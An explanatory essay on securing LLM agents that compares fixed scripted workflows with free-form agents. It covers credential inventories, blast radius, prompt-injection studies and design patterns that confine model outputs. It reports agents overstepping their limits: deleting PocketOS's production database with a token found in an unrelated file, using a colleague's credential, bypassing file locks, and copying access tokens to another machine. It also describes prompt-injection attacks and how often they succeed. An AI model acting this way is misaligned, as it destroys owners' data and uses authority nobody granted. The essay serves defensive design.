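# Scripted workflows versus free-form AI agents as a security design choice

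## Scripted workflows, free-form agents and the credentials they use

Companies now use large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text, for jobs that involve taking actions as well as writing, such as sorting support mail, paying refunds and repairing software. Developers of these systems have to decide how much of the job the model directs. In a scripted workflow, people write a program with fixed steps, and the program calls a model at some of them. In a free-form agent, the model chooses each next action in a loop, based on what it has read so far, until it judges the job done. Developers mostly compare the two on cost and flexibility, but the choice also affects security, because the designs differ greatly in how much a model's mistake or text planted by an outsider can make the system do.

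### How a model comes to act

A model on its own cannot open a file or send an email. It acts through a harness, which is ordinary software that sends the model text and carries out its requests. The harness first gives the model a description of the available tools, such as one that runs commands on a computer and one that looks up a customer. When the model's reply contains a request in the agreed format (a tool call), the harness runs the named tool with the given arguments, appends the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents this loop as an algorithm in which a list of messages grows with each reply and tool result until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its maximum number of turns.

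Most useful tools, such as bug trackers, mail servers and banks, accept a request only if it comes with a credential (a password, key or token). Many tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. The model's text cannot authorize a request by itself. The harness, or a program it starts, adds the credential, and the service then treats the request as a valid one from the credential's owner. The service cannot distinguish a request the owner wanted from one the model wrote after misreading a web page.

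Pirch and colleagues compare this arrangement to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel, the core program that controls which requests go through. They also point out that safety advice in the model's instructions only guides its output, and that later text can override it. A rule that must always hold therefore belongs in the software that handles the tool call.

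### One job built two ways

Suppose a software project lets the public file bug reports, and each new report needs one of four labels. The bug tracker changes a label only for a request that carries the project's token. As a scripted workflow, the job looks like this:

```
token  = load_secret("tracker")         # TOKEN: in the script's memory
report = tracker.read(report_id, token)
answer = model("Choose crash, docs, feature or question: " + report)


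# the model gets no token and no tools
if answer not in [crash, docs, feature, question]:
    answer = "needs-human"
tracker.set_label(report_id, answer, token)
```

As a free-form agent with access to a shell (a program that runs typed commands), it looks like this:

```
shell.environment["TRACKER_TOKEN"] = load_secret("tracker")


# TOKEN: where any command can read it
text = "Label the new bug report. You can run shell commands."
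repeat at most 50 times:
    reply = model(text)
    if reply has no tool call: stop
    result = shell.run(reply.command)   # runs with the token in reach
    text = text + reply + result
```

In the workflow, the model can only choose one of five labels for one report. A stranger who writes a misleading report may cause it to be mislabeled. The agent is more useful because it can search for duplicates, look through the source code and check whether the crash is real before it picks a label. But the model now reads the stranger's report when choosing its next command, and the shell will run any command it chooses, including one that prints the token.

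Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction. Its workflows follow "predefined code paths", while in its agents the model directs its own process and use of tools. The guide recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and it advises developers to start with the simplest design that works. Its categories do not map neatly onto security, which depends on how much the model's output can trigger. One pattern it classes as a workflow has a central model divide the job into subtasks that nobody listed beforehand. A script that asked a model for a shell command and then ran it would have fixed steps but most of the dangers of an agent.

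### Three ways a run goes wrong

Prompt injection is text in something a model reads that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models are useful because they follow instructions in the text they receive, but they cannot reliably tell whose instructions those are. He distinguishes prompt injection, where the victim is usually the user, from jailbreaking, where users themselves trick a model into embarrassing output. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which data typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that there may never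 be a similar fix for models, because a model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

The best public measure of how often such attacks succeed comes from a three-week competition on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and kept it out of its final answer to the user. About 3.2% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

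Dziemian and colleagues treat those rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom do. But the rates are per attempt, so they understate the risk from a persistent attacker. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who sent 200 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a sense of scale. Attackers can also develop an attack on one model and use it on another. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

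Newer models have improved, but unevenly. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Yet in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average, and the small GPT-5-Nano was compromised less often (8.4%) than the larger GPT-5 (26.3%). The tests differ too much to compare 19.6% with 3.2%, but with either result a designer has to assume that some injections will succeed.

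Even without an attacker, a model can misread a report number or delete the wrong folder because two folders have similar names. Anthropic warns that errors can compound in agents. For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with no chance to recover, has only about a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. The labelling workflow has one model step, and a mistake there affects only the label.

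A model can also overstep its task to finish it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents harmless requests and counted the actions that nobody had authorised. One request was to tidy a folder that held some rubbish and the only backup of a live system's credentials, and three of the four agents deleted the backup. When the prompt spelled out what the agent could touch, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped. Without that passage, it overstepped in 17.1% of the matched scenarios. The harness made an even larger difference. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside a harness that stops to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% inside the most permissive one.

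Agents can overstep by using other people's credentials. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had a second model continue them by playing the user. In one scenario, the service rejected the agent's own credential while a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Three recent models each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 cases. This probably understates the tendency, since in some runs the agent never found the file. In another scenario, the agent needed to edit a file that someone had locked, and the models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 cases. With an explicit rule against this, two of the models never did it, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still did it 13 times.

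Such behaviour also occurs outside tests. Lim and Neo cite a case that OpenAI reported, in which its GPT-5.6 Sol model copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job running. OpenAI also reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that the new models went beyond the user's intent more readily than GPT-5.5.

### Blast radius and least privilege

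These failure rates change with the model, the harness and the wording of the prompt, so nobody can guarantee what they will be next month. The authority a run can reach is much easier to establish. A run's blast radius is the most harm it could do with that authority if every choice it made were the worst possible.

Prompt injection is the reason to judge even a model that behaves well 99 times in 100 by its worst case. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reasons that anyone who gets hostile text in front of a model should be treated as having complete control over what it does next, including its tool calls. David C similarly defines the impact of an injection as whatever could happen if the attacker had the tools directly. A worst-case measure also covers error and overstepping, because neither can do more damage than a determined attacker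 with the same tools.

In the labelling workflow, the blast radius of the model's choices is a wrong label. The agent's blast radius depends on its token. If a maintainer made the token in a hurry and gave it every permission on the account, the blast radius includes the project's code, the account's other repositories and the project's release process, along with any file the shell can open. A wide blast radius means that a lot depends on the model behaving well, but it does not show that harm is likely.

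The principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s, shrinks that radius by giving every program and user only the permissions the job requires. It limits damage from accidents as much as from attacks, so it suits all three kinds of failure. It is much easier to apply to a workflow than to an agent. The labelling script reads reports and sets labels, so its token needs only those two permissions, and anyone can check this by reading six lines of code. An agent's steps aren't decided until it runs, so its owner has to guess which permissions it will need. If the owner grants too few, the agent fails halfway, so owners are tempted to grant too many.

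### Theft and misuse

A credential can be stolen or misused, and the two call for different defences. In theft, a copy of the secret leaves the run, and whoever gets it can use it from another machine, weeks later, for anything the credential allows, until it expires or someone cancels it. In misuse, the secret stays where it was, but the run itself sends harmful requests with a credential it can use. Stopping the run stops the misuse but doesn't undo damage such as deleted records.

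Willison describes a demonstration in which the security company PromptArmor used a doctored web page, posing as a guide for programmers, to make Google's Antigravity coding tool steal credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a browser. In Lim and Neo's test, the agent misused the colleague's credential on the spot. The tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol copied fall between theft and misuse, because no thief had them but they were now on a second machine where a thief might find them.

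Credential theft and misuse can require different defences. A credential broker is a separate program that holds the secret and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. This can prevent theft, but the broker will also add the secret to harmful requests. Limits on what the requests can do address misuse. One example is staged writes, which a separate program checks before applying them.

Misuse of permissions without theft is an old problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler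 had permission, and the billing records were lost. The user never had access to that file and stole nothing.

Norm Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own and the user's, with no way to specify which to use for a given request. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The compiler would write its debugging output only through a reference supplied by the user, and a user without access to the billing file could not supply a reference to it.

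The bug-labelling agent is in the compiler's position because it carries the project's token and takes direction from reports that strangers write. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair his compiler because its code treated a file name only as a file name. A model can't be repaired the same way because it may treat any sentence in a report as an order, so a designer has to limit what the order can achieve.

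Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three things that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them stops an attacker from using the agent to steal the data. The labelling agent has all three, because it holds a token and can read the project's private files, it reads bug reports from the public, and its shell can reach the internet. Cutting the shell's internet access may not be enough, because the agent could still post a secret as a public comment on the tracker, and Willison notes that even loading an image or offering the user a link can send data out. The model call in the labelling workflow also reads untrusted text, but it has no access to secrets and outputs only a label. The trifecta covers only leaks. An agent with no private data could still use its labelling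 token to close every report in the tracker.

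## Finding every credential a run can reach

The bug-labelling agent's shell runs under somebody's account on some machine and can open any file that account can open. Its blast radius therefore includes whatever the secrets in those files permit, as well as the tracker token, which its owner would probably name as its only credential. The first step in building or judging an agent is to list every secret its process could read, whether or not anyone meant it to. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database for a weekend through a token whose permissions nobody had checked.

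### The PocketOS deletion

Most of the public details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published about 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. On Friday 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran into a login mismatch and decided, without asking, to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found the Railway token it needed in a file unrelated to the job and sent the request. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and was deleted in nine seconds.

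PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. Crane did not know that it could also delete disks. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine. The token covered the whole account, the broadest scope Railway offers. Crane writes that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that tokens for a single workspace or project did exist, but that the steps for creating one didn't make the difference obvious. Even with a project token, the agent might still have been able to delete the database, because Railway's narrower tokens differ in which projects and environments they cover. Abdelwahab describes no token for a customer's own scripts that can change domains but can't delete disks.

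According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept off-site copies in case of a disaster at its data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's message of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Some accounts don't include the recovery, such as the OECD's incident database entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which lists significant data loss. Railway has since changed its API, the interface that programs use, to delay deletions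 by 48 hours, as its website already did.

PocketOS was lucky that the agent deleted a whole volume rather than data inside a database. In a later thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data inside a database asked for the same rescue. The person who replied said this was a very different scenario, because the safeguard had covered the deletion of a whole volume.

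Railway's account confirms the request, the token and its scope. Only Crane reports the login mismatch, the nine seconds and the token's original purpose. Crane also published the agent's "confession", which listed the rules it had broken, but a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation, which is weak evidence of why it acted. Crane describes no attacker, so this was a case of the agent overstepping. An inventory would have shown the danger beforehand by listing a token meant for web addresses as "whole account, any action, long-lived".

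### Where to look

The search starts with the machine the agent runs on and the operating-system account it runs under. The agent can reach any place in the table that this account can read, whatever its task or instructions. The list of secrets should record each one's name and location but never its value. A person or a script should do the search, because an agent that does it will read the values.

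| Place | How secrets get there |
|---|---|
| Environment variables | The system hands these named values to a program when it starts, and programs it launches usually inherit them |
| Configuration files | Tools keep keys in the user's home folder, and setup guides tell people to paste them in |
| Project files | People leave keys in scripts, settings and agent instructions, and older versions stay in the project's history |
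| Saved logins | Editors, browsers and command-line tools store session tokens so that the user stays signed in |
| Cloud machine identity | A rented server can ask its cloud provider for credentials at any time |
| Logs and tool output | Programs print tokens, often because a developer was once looking for a bug |
| Chat history and memory files | The harness saves what the model read and wrote |

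Configuration files have become a larger problem as people connect agents to more tools. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of those, 2,117 still worked. It also examined 6,943 machines infected with malware and found 33,185 different secrets, nearly five per machine. Build servers, which compile and test code automatically, made up 59% of those machines, so the inventory has to cover them as well as laptops.

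Project files now include instructions that people write for agents, and these can contain credentials. Radware's *The New .env* found that in two thirds of the projects that leaked a credential through an agent instruction file, the credential appeared in none of the other documentation. Saved logins are often poorly protected too. Roy Paz's *CursorJacking* describes how Cursor keeps API keys and session tokens in an ordinary database file that any Cursor extension can read. When the researchers reported this, Cursor replied that users are responsible for deciding which extensions to trust.

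Cloud machine identity is the easiest credential to miss, because a search through the files will not find it. A program on a cloud server can request temporary credentials from an internal address, and the provider issues them with whatever rights the server's owner gave the machine. Microsoft (2026) analyzed malicious packages from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, that requested the machine's credentials and used them to list and read the owner's stored secrets in more than 16 cloud regions. An agent with a shell on such a server could make the same requests.

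### From the list to the blast radius

For each secret, the inventory needs to record what it permits, on which systems and for how long. Suppose a maintainer runs the labelling agent on a personal laptop. The list might look like this:

| Secret and location | What it permits | Systems | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker token, environment variable | Read reports, set labels | Bug tracker, this project | 30 days |
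| Publishing token, home folder | Release new versions of the software | Public package library | No expiry |
| Saved login of a command-line tool | Read and change code | Every project the maintainer works on, including an employer's | Until the maintainer signs out |
| Cloud key, old script in the project's history | Read files and stored secrets | The project's cloud account | Until someone cancels it |

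The job needs only the first row. With the second, the worst case is a malicious release that reaches everyone who installs the software. The fourth does the most damage to the estimate, because the cloud account holds further secrets, and each of those has a row of its own. So the list has to grow until nothing on it opens anything new:

```
found = secrets the agent's account can read
repeat:
    new = secrets that anything in found can open
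    if new adds nothing to found: stop
    found = found + new
blast_radius = everything that any secret in found permits
               + everything the account can do without a secret
```

The last line matters because an agent can delete the user's own files without any credential. If the owner can't find out what a token permits, the safe entry is "everything", which would have been correct at PocketOS.

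If the maintainer runs the labelling script on the same laptop, the same secrets are there, but the script's model has no tools that could reach them. The full list of credentials would still matter if someone tampered with the script. It would also matter if a developer gave one step a tool for reading files, because the model could then choose to read credentials.

### How secrets get into the model's text

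A secret the process can read does no harm unless something reads it. Once a command or file-reading tool returns the secret, it normally goes to the model's provider with every later turn, and the harness may also save it in a transcript. An attacker can then use an injected instruction to request the secret directly, without the agent having to search for it.

Coding agents can send credentials to model providers during ordinary work. Kevin Roleke put realistic fake secrets in six projects, asked agents to look around the code and help with setup, and recorded everything they sent to Anthropic and OpenAI. Every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. The test was small and the prompt pointed towards configuration files, but people often give agents that kind of job.

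The largest study of how this happens concerns agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task and are shared through online marketplaces. A skill usually runs with all the rights of the program that started it (known as ambient authority), so nobody has to grant it a particular credential. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP. They searched the text and code for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate under Claude Code in a closed container with fake credentials, three times normally and three times with a hostile instruction in the outside content it read. Suspicious behaviour appeared in 1,427 skills, and three researchers checked each of these against its documentation.

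The sample contained 520 confirmed affected skills (3.1%), with 1,708 separate issues. Of these skills, 83 were malicious and 437 were carelessly written. The carelessly written ones accounted for 1,371 issues, and in 1,007 of those (73.5%) a program exposed the secret in its output, mostly through debugging print statements that developers had forgotten to remove. Printing a secret does little harm in a developer's own terminal, where only the developer sees it, but a harness captures the output as a tool result and passes it to the model. One skill for Google's office software printed an access token together with the refresh token that can obtain new ones.

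Chen and colleagues count a secret as leaked once it reaches the model's text, so their figures measure exposure and are weak evidence of how many secrets anyone stole. Of the careless skills, 237 leaked the credential in at most one of the three ordinary runs but did leak it when the hostile instruction was present. Other features of the study lower the count, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and lost track of a secret once the program copied it into another variable, and each test run stopped after two minutes. The 3.1% also comes from a single marketplace. Printed output should be able to expose secrets wherever a harness feeds program output to a model, so an inventory has to include what the agent's tools print as well as what they store.

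Saved approvals can also expose credentials, even beyond the developer's machine. Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands, and if the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in a settings file in the project folder. If the rule records the exact command and the command contained a password, the file contains the password too. Claude Code configures git, the program that tracks versions of a project, to ignore that file. But GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that this setting stays on the developer's machine, so copies of the project on other computers don't have that protection.

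The security company Apiiro searched public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for the file in early November 2026. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies, 1,122 of which held at least one real secret. Those copies held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Including older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved chat transcripts raises the total to 2,539. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* adds that Apiiro also found secrets in agents' memory files and handoff notes, and that it advises developers to treat every agent folder as if it holds secrets.

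Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key did. A separate count by GitGuardian, reported in Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), covered everything that people had uploaded since January 2025. It found 31,088 secrets, of which 5,343, about one in six, worked when detected. The monthly number fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and GitGuardian does not know why. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, since the program excludes any it creates. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 instances and found every secret in a rule of exactly the form that the approval prompt writes. The exclusion stays behind on one machine, which would explain both Cherny's account and GitGuardian's finding.

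iTnews reports that one popular scanner flagged 564 of these 1,122 files and another flagged 643, while 215 got past both. Scanners look for recognisable formats, such as the fixed prefix of a cloud key, but a password inside a command is often an ordinary word. Anyone making an inventory should run a scanner and then read the agent's settings, memory and history files.

Secrets accumulate in chat history even if nobody uploads anything. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, reports a case from the security company NordLayer in which a coding assistant on a routine code review could not find its configuration file, so it read out the computer's environment variables, including live passwords. Across ten sessions the assistant repeatedly read whole configuration files, which exposed production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. An agent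 that opens a whole file to find one setting puts every other line into its text too. If the harness keeps transcripts, ten sessions can leave ten copies of the same password, and each copy belongs in the inventory.

### Encrypted files and instructions not to look

Developers who find a password in a readable file often encrypt the file, which protects the password from someone who has a copy of the file but not the key, such as a thief with a stolen backup. But the agent runs with the user's own rights, so if the user's deployment script can decrypt the file without anyone typing a password, the agent can run the script or do what the script does.

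Malware already works this way. HEAL Security describes a tampered release of a developer tool that collected, among other things, items from the password manager 1Password that the victim's command line could reach. The vault's encryption was intact, but the malware ran as the user, who had access. The malicious packages Microsoft described targeted cloud secrets that were also in an encrypted store, but the machine's identity was enough to open it. Encryption helps if each use requires something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint, and if that approval doesn't unlock the vault for every program on the machine.

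Blocking one route to a secret can leave others open. Claude Code has a version that runs on GitHub's build servers and responds to bug reports and comments, much as the labelling agent would. This version could strip secrets from the environment of the shell commands it ran, but Microsoft (2026) found that its file-reading tool lacked the same protection. The tool could open a system file containing the process's own environment, including the project's Anthropic key. Anthropic has since blocked access to such files. A run can reach a secret if any of the agent's tools can, so checking the shell alone is not enough.

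Instructions are weaker still, although explicit limits reduced overstepping in the tests by Qu and colleagues and by Lim and Neo. At PocketOS, the agent had a rule against unrequested destructive git commands. It deleted the database through Railway's API, which the rule did not cover. In the NordLayer case, earlier warnings did not carry over to later sessions. An instruction makes an agent less likely to use a secret, but the secret stays on the list with the same permissions.

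A credential comes off the list only when the agent's process can no longer reach it. The owner can delete a credential that nobody needs, run the agent under a separate account or on a machine that never had the credential, or keep the credential in a credential broker. If a credential must stay within the agent's reach, replacing it with a narrower token reduces the danger.

### How fast attackers use a leaked secret

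A forgotten key in an old file is a more urgent problem than it used to be, because attackers can now use AI agents to look for it. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that attackers have used AI agents since August 2026 to search GitHub for leaked secrets and try the valid ones on companies' cloud accounts.

Microsoft published a case on 5 November in which an attacker's agent found an application's leaked password in a public project and signed in as that application. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for secrets. As in the inventory loop, one secret opened a store that contained more. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* reports that the agent's first requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version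 of the interface, and that the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five minutes came from a single observed case and is not an average. Help Net Security ties the case to ARTEX, an open-source program for automated security testing, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

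An agent can find such secrets without a secret scanner. Help Net Security describes a test in which GitGuardian hid nine credentials in a simulated project and pointed a copy of ARTEX, with no scanner, at it. Whenever the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine, including a key that a developer had removed in the next version. It began looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions only asked for a general security review. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test measured only discovery.

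Deleting a secret from a file does little once the file has been public, because the project's history and other people's copies still contain it. Chen and colleagues found that after developers removed credentials from 107 skill projects, the credentials survived in more than 50 independent copies. The owner has to cancel the credential at the service that issued it, then check that service's records for keys or accounts an intruder may have created. Many owners never cancel exposed credentials. When GitGuardian retested secrets in January 2026 that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked.

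## Writing a fixed workflow with the model in a few narrow steps

If an agent has access to too many credentials, its owner can often remove most of them by replacing the agent with a script. Many jobs people give agents, such as labelling bug reports or sorting invoices, have steps that someone could write down beforehand. Only some of those steps require understanding ordinary language, and a model can do those without tools or credentials.

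### Building the workflow in order

The developer first writes the steps in ordinary code, then adds a model call wherever the job needs a judgement about language. In the labelling job, the model only chooses the label. The code fixes how often the model runs and where its answer goes, so nothing a stranger writes in a report can add a step.

The developer then writes one narrow question for each gap, such as "Which of these four kinds is it?", so that the model only picks from a list. An instruction like "Handle this report" would let the model decide what handling means. If the project also needs a severity rating for the bug, the script asks for it in a separate call, so the developer can test each question on its own.

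Developers tend to give such small questions to small, cheap models, which can be easier to manipulate. HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査* describes a study by Radware and the Technion, an Israeli university, that found 43 malicious hidden instructions on GitHub. The researchers tested them on five models. Four followed none of them, but gpt-5.6-luna, a fast model of the kind people choose for processing reports in bulk, followed 8. The rest of the workflow therefore has to be safe even when the model follows a malicious instruction.

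Most of that safety comes from restricting the model's answer to an item from a list, a number, a yes or no, or the identifier of a record. Free text could carry an injected instruction on to the next model or program. Most model providers offer a setting, usually called structured outputs, that enforces this restriction. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends passing only fixed fields between the steps of a workflow, though it warns that this doesn't remove the risk of injection entirely.

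Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested closed answers on three agents. In each, one model read the untrusted text and could pass only numbers, yes-or-no values and items from a fixed list to a second model, which chose the actions. The shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was, and used the median of each score. Without closed answers, instructions planted in a review turned the shopping agent away from the right product in 31.7% of cases, and a calendar agent that arranged meetings by email leaked its user's calendar in 63% of threads. With closed answers, both rates fell to zero and both agents did their jobs as well as before.

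The zeros are due more to the design than to the test, which used one fixed attack text per agent. A single number can't contain an instruction, but an attacker can still make it wrong. For example, a dishonest reviewer can still get a product a 10, and Jacob and colleagues don't claim to prevent such deception. They also cap the length of lists, because a list of several hundred numbers could spell out a sentence.

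A small form also slows leaks. One choice among five labels carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. If the text the model reads contained a 240-bit secret and the labels were public, an attacker would need more than a hundred reports to extract it. The attack is slow but possible, so the secret should not be in that text.

Next, the script checks that the values in the answer make sense for this run, since the provider's setting enforces only the form. Identifiers need the most care. A script labelling report 512 should use the number it started with, never one the model returned. If the model has to choose a record, such as an earlier report that the new one repeats, the script can offer ten candidates, accept only one of them, and send any other answer to a person.

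The list of allowed answers also needs review, because some projects start an agent or another program only after a maintainer adds a particular label. If the model can choose that label, a stranger can start the program by writing a report that leads the model to choose it.

Finally, a separate step acts on the checked answer, and only that step holds the credential:

```
step 1: read          # no tracker token, no tools
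    answer = model("Choose crash, docs, feature or question: " + report.text)

step 2: act           # TOKEN: only here; this step never sees report.text
    if answer not in [crash, docs, feature, question]:
        answer = "needs-human"
    tracker.set_label(report.id, answer, token)   # id from the tracker
```

The earlier version of this script kept the token in the same program as the model call. Running the two steps on separate machines keeps the token out of the model's reach even if a later developer gives the reading step a tool. The reading step still needs a key for the model's provider, so the inventory should include that key.

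### Three patterns for the model's steps

Some jobs are more complex than labelling. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to limit a model that reads untrusted text, in a paper that Willison discusses in an article of the same name. They start from the rule that once a model has read such text, the text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Three of the six suit a script whose steps people have fixed.

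In the action-selector pattern, the model turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the result. A shop's chatbot might be able to link the customer to their last order, their password settings or their payment settings. Hostile text in an order record has no effect, because the record never reaches the model. A customer's own message can still make the model pick the wrong action, for instance if it includes text pasted from an attacker's website. That does little harm with these three actions but would do more if one of them cancelled an order. The program also has to take the customer's identity from the login, or a message could name someone else's order. The drawback of the pattern is that the chatbot can't help with a request that nobody foresaw.

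The map-reduce pattern suits jobs with many documents. Suppose a program has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. If one agent reads every file, instructions in a single hostile file could lead it to send other files elsewhere. In the map step, the program instead makes a separate model call for each file and asks only whether it is an invoice. The reduce step then emails the files identified as invoices. A hostile file cannot affect how the program treats other files or where the email goes. It can still be wrongly accepted as an invoice, but anyone who can add a file to the folder could achieve that with a convincing fake.

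Beurer-Kellner and colleagues allow a second model to write the email in the reduce step. That model should not see the files' contents, or even their names if strangers can choose them, because a file name can also contain an instruction. Ordinary code that attaches the files to a standard message avoids the problem. The same pattern works for job applications, where one call per résumé fills in fields such as years of experience and code ranks the candidates. Hidden instructions in a résumé can exaggerate that applicant's experience but can't change the fields recorded for other applicants.

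Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own request. For example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a huge discount. The system has the model turn the request into a database query for current offers, then deletes the customer's message before a model writes the reply. The message can still influence the query, and therefore which offers come back, but it can no longer change the wording or the price.

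Even after the system deletes untrusted text, an injected instruction may reach later steps, depending on what the system keeps. In one of the paper's medical examples, a model summarises a patient's symptoms, and the system then removes the patient's message. A free-text summary can carry an injected instruction into the next step, so the designers also consider replacing it with a form with fixed fields. In another example, a chatbot answers questions about a medicine only by showing passages from the medicine's leaflet. A user can't make it say anything that isn't in the leaflet but might get it to leave out a passage on who should not take the drug.

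### How a fixed script can still fail

GitHub runs scripts called workflows when something happens in a project, such as a new bug report (an "issue"). Despite the name, a step in a workflow can be a complete free-form agent. Projects build workflows partly from ready-made components called actions, and several actions run coding agents. The workflow's fixed order is then a poor guide to what happens inside the agent's step.

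*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) identifies two routes for attacks that enter through these scripts. In the prompt-to-agent route, a stranger's text reaches a model that has tools and inherits the permissions of its job. In the prompt-to-script route, the model may have no tools, but a later script acts on its answer as if a maintainer had typed it.

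The main example has both flaws. OpenAI's project for its coding agent Codex uses a script to label new issues. The first job puts the issue's title and text into a Codex agent's prompt and asks for suitable labels. A wildcard setting lets anyone with a GitHub account start the agent. The job only needs a list of labels, but the agent has tools, and a hostile issue might influence how it uses them.

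The second job takes the agent's labels and applies them with GitHub's command-line program. It never receives the issue's text, and it gets the issue number from GitHub, both good choices. But in the simplified version that Wang and colleagues print, it applies any label the agent returns. Replacing the agent with a plain model call would close the first route. Checking each label against a fixed list would limit the harm from the second to a wrong choice among permitted labels. OpenAI acknowledged the report.

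The prompt-to-script route becomes more dangerous as the later script relies on more of the model's answer. Google published an example script in which its Gemini agent sorted issues. The script checked the labels but took the issue number from the agent's answer, so one hostile issue could change the labels on another. More than 100 scripts elsewhere copied this example or closely resembled it before Google fixed it. GitHub's template for summarising new issues was worse because it pasted a one-paragraph summary, written by a model with no tools, into a shell command. Part of the summary could run as a command, in a step that held a token. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the scripts that Wang and colleagues flagged still used the old version.

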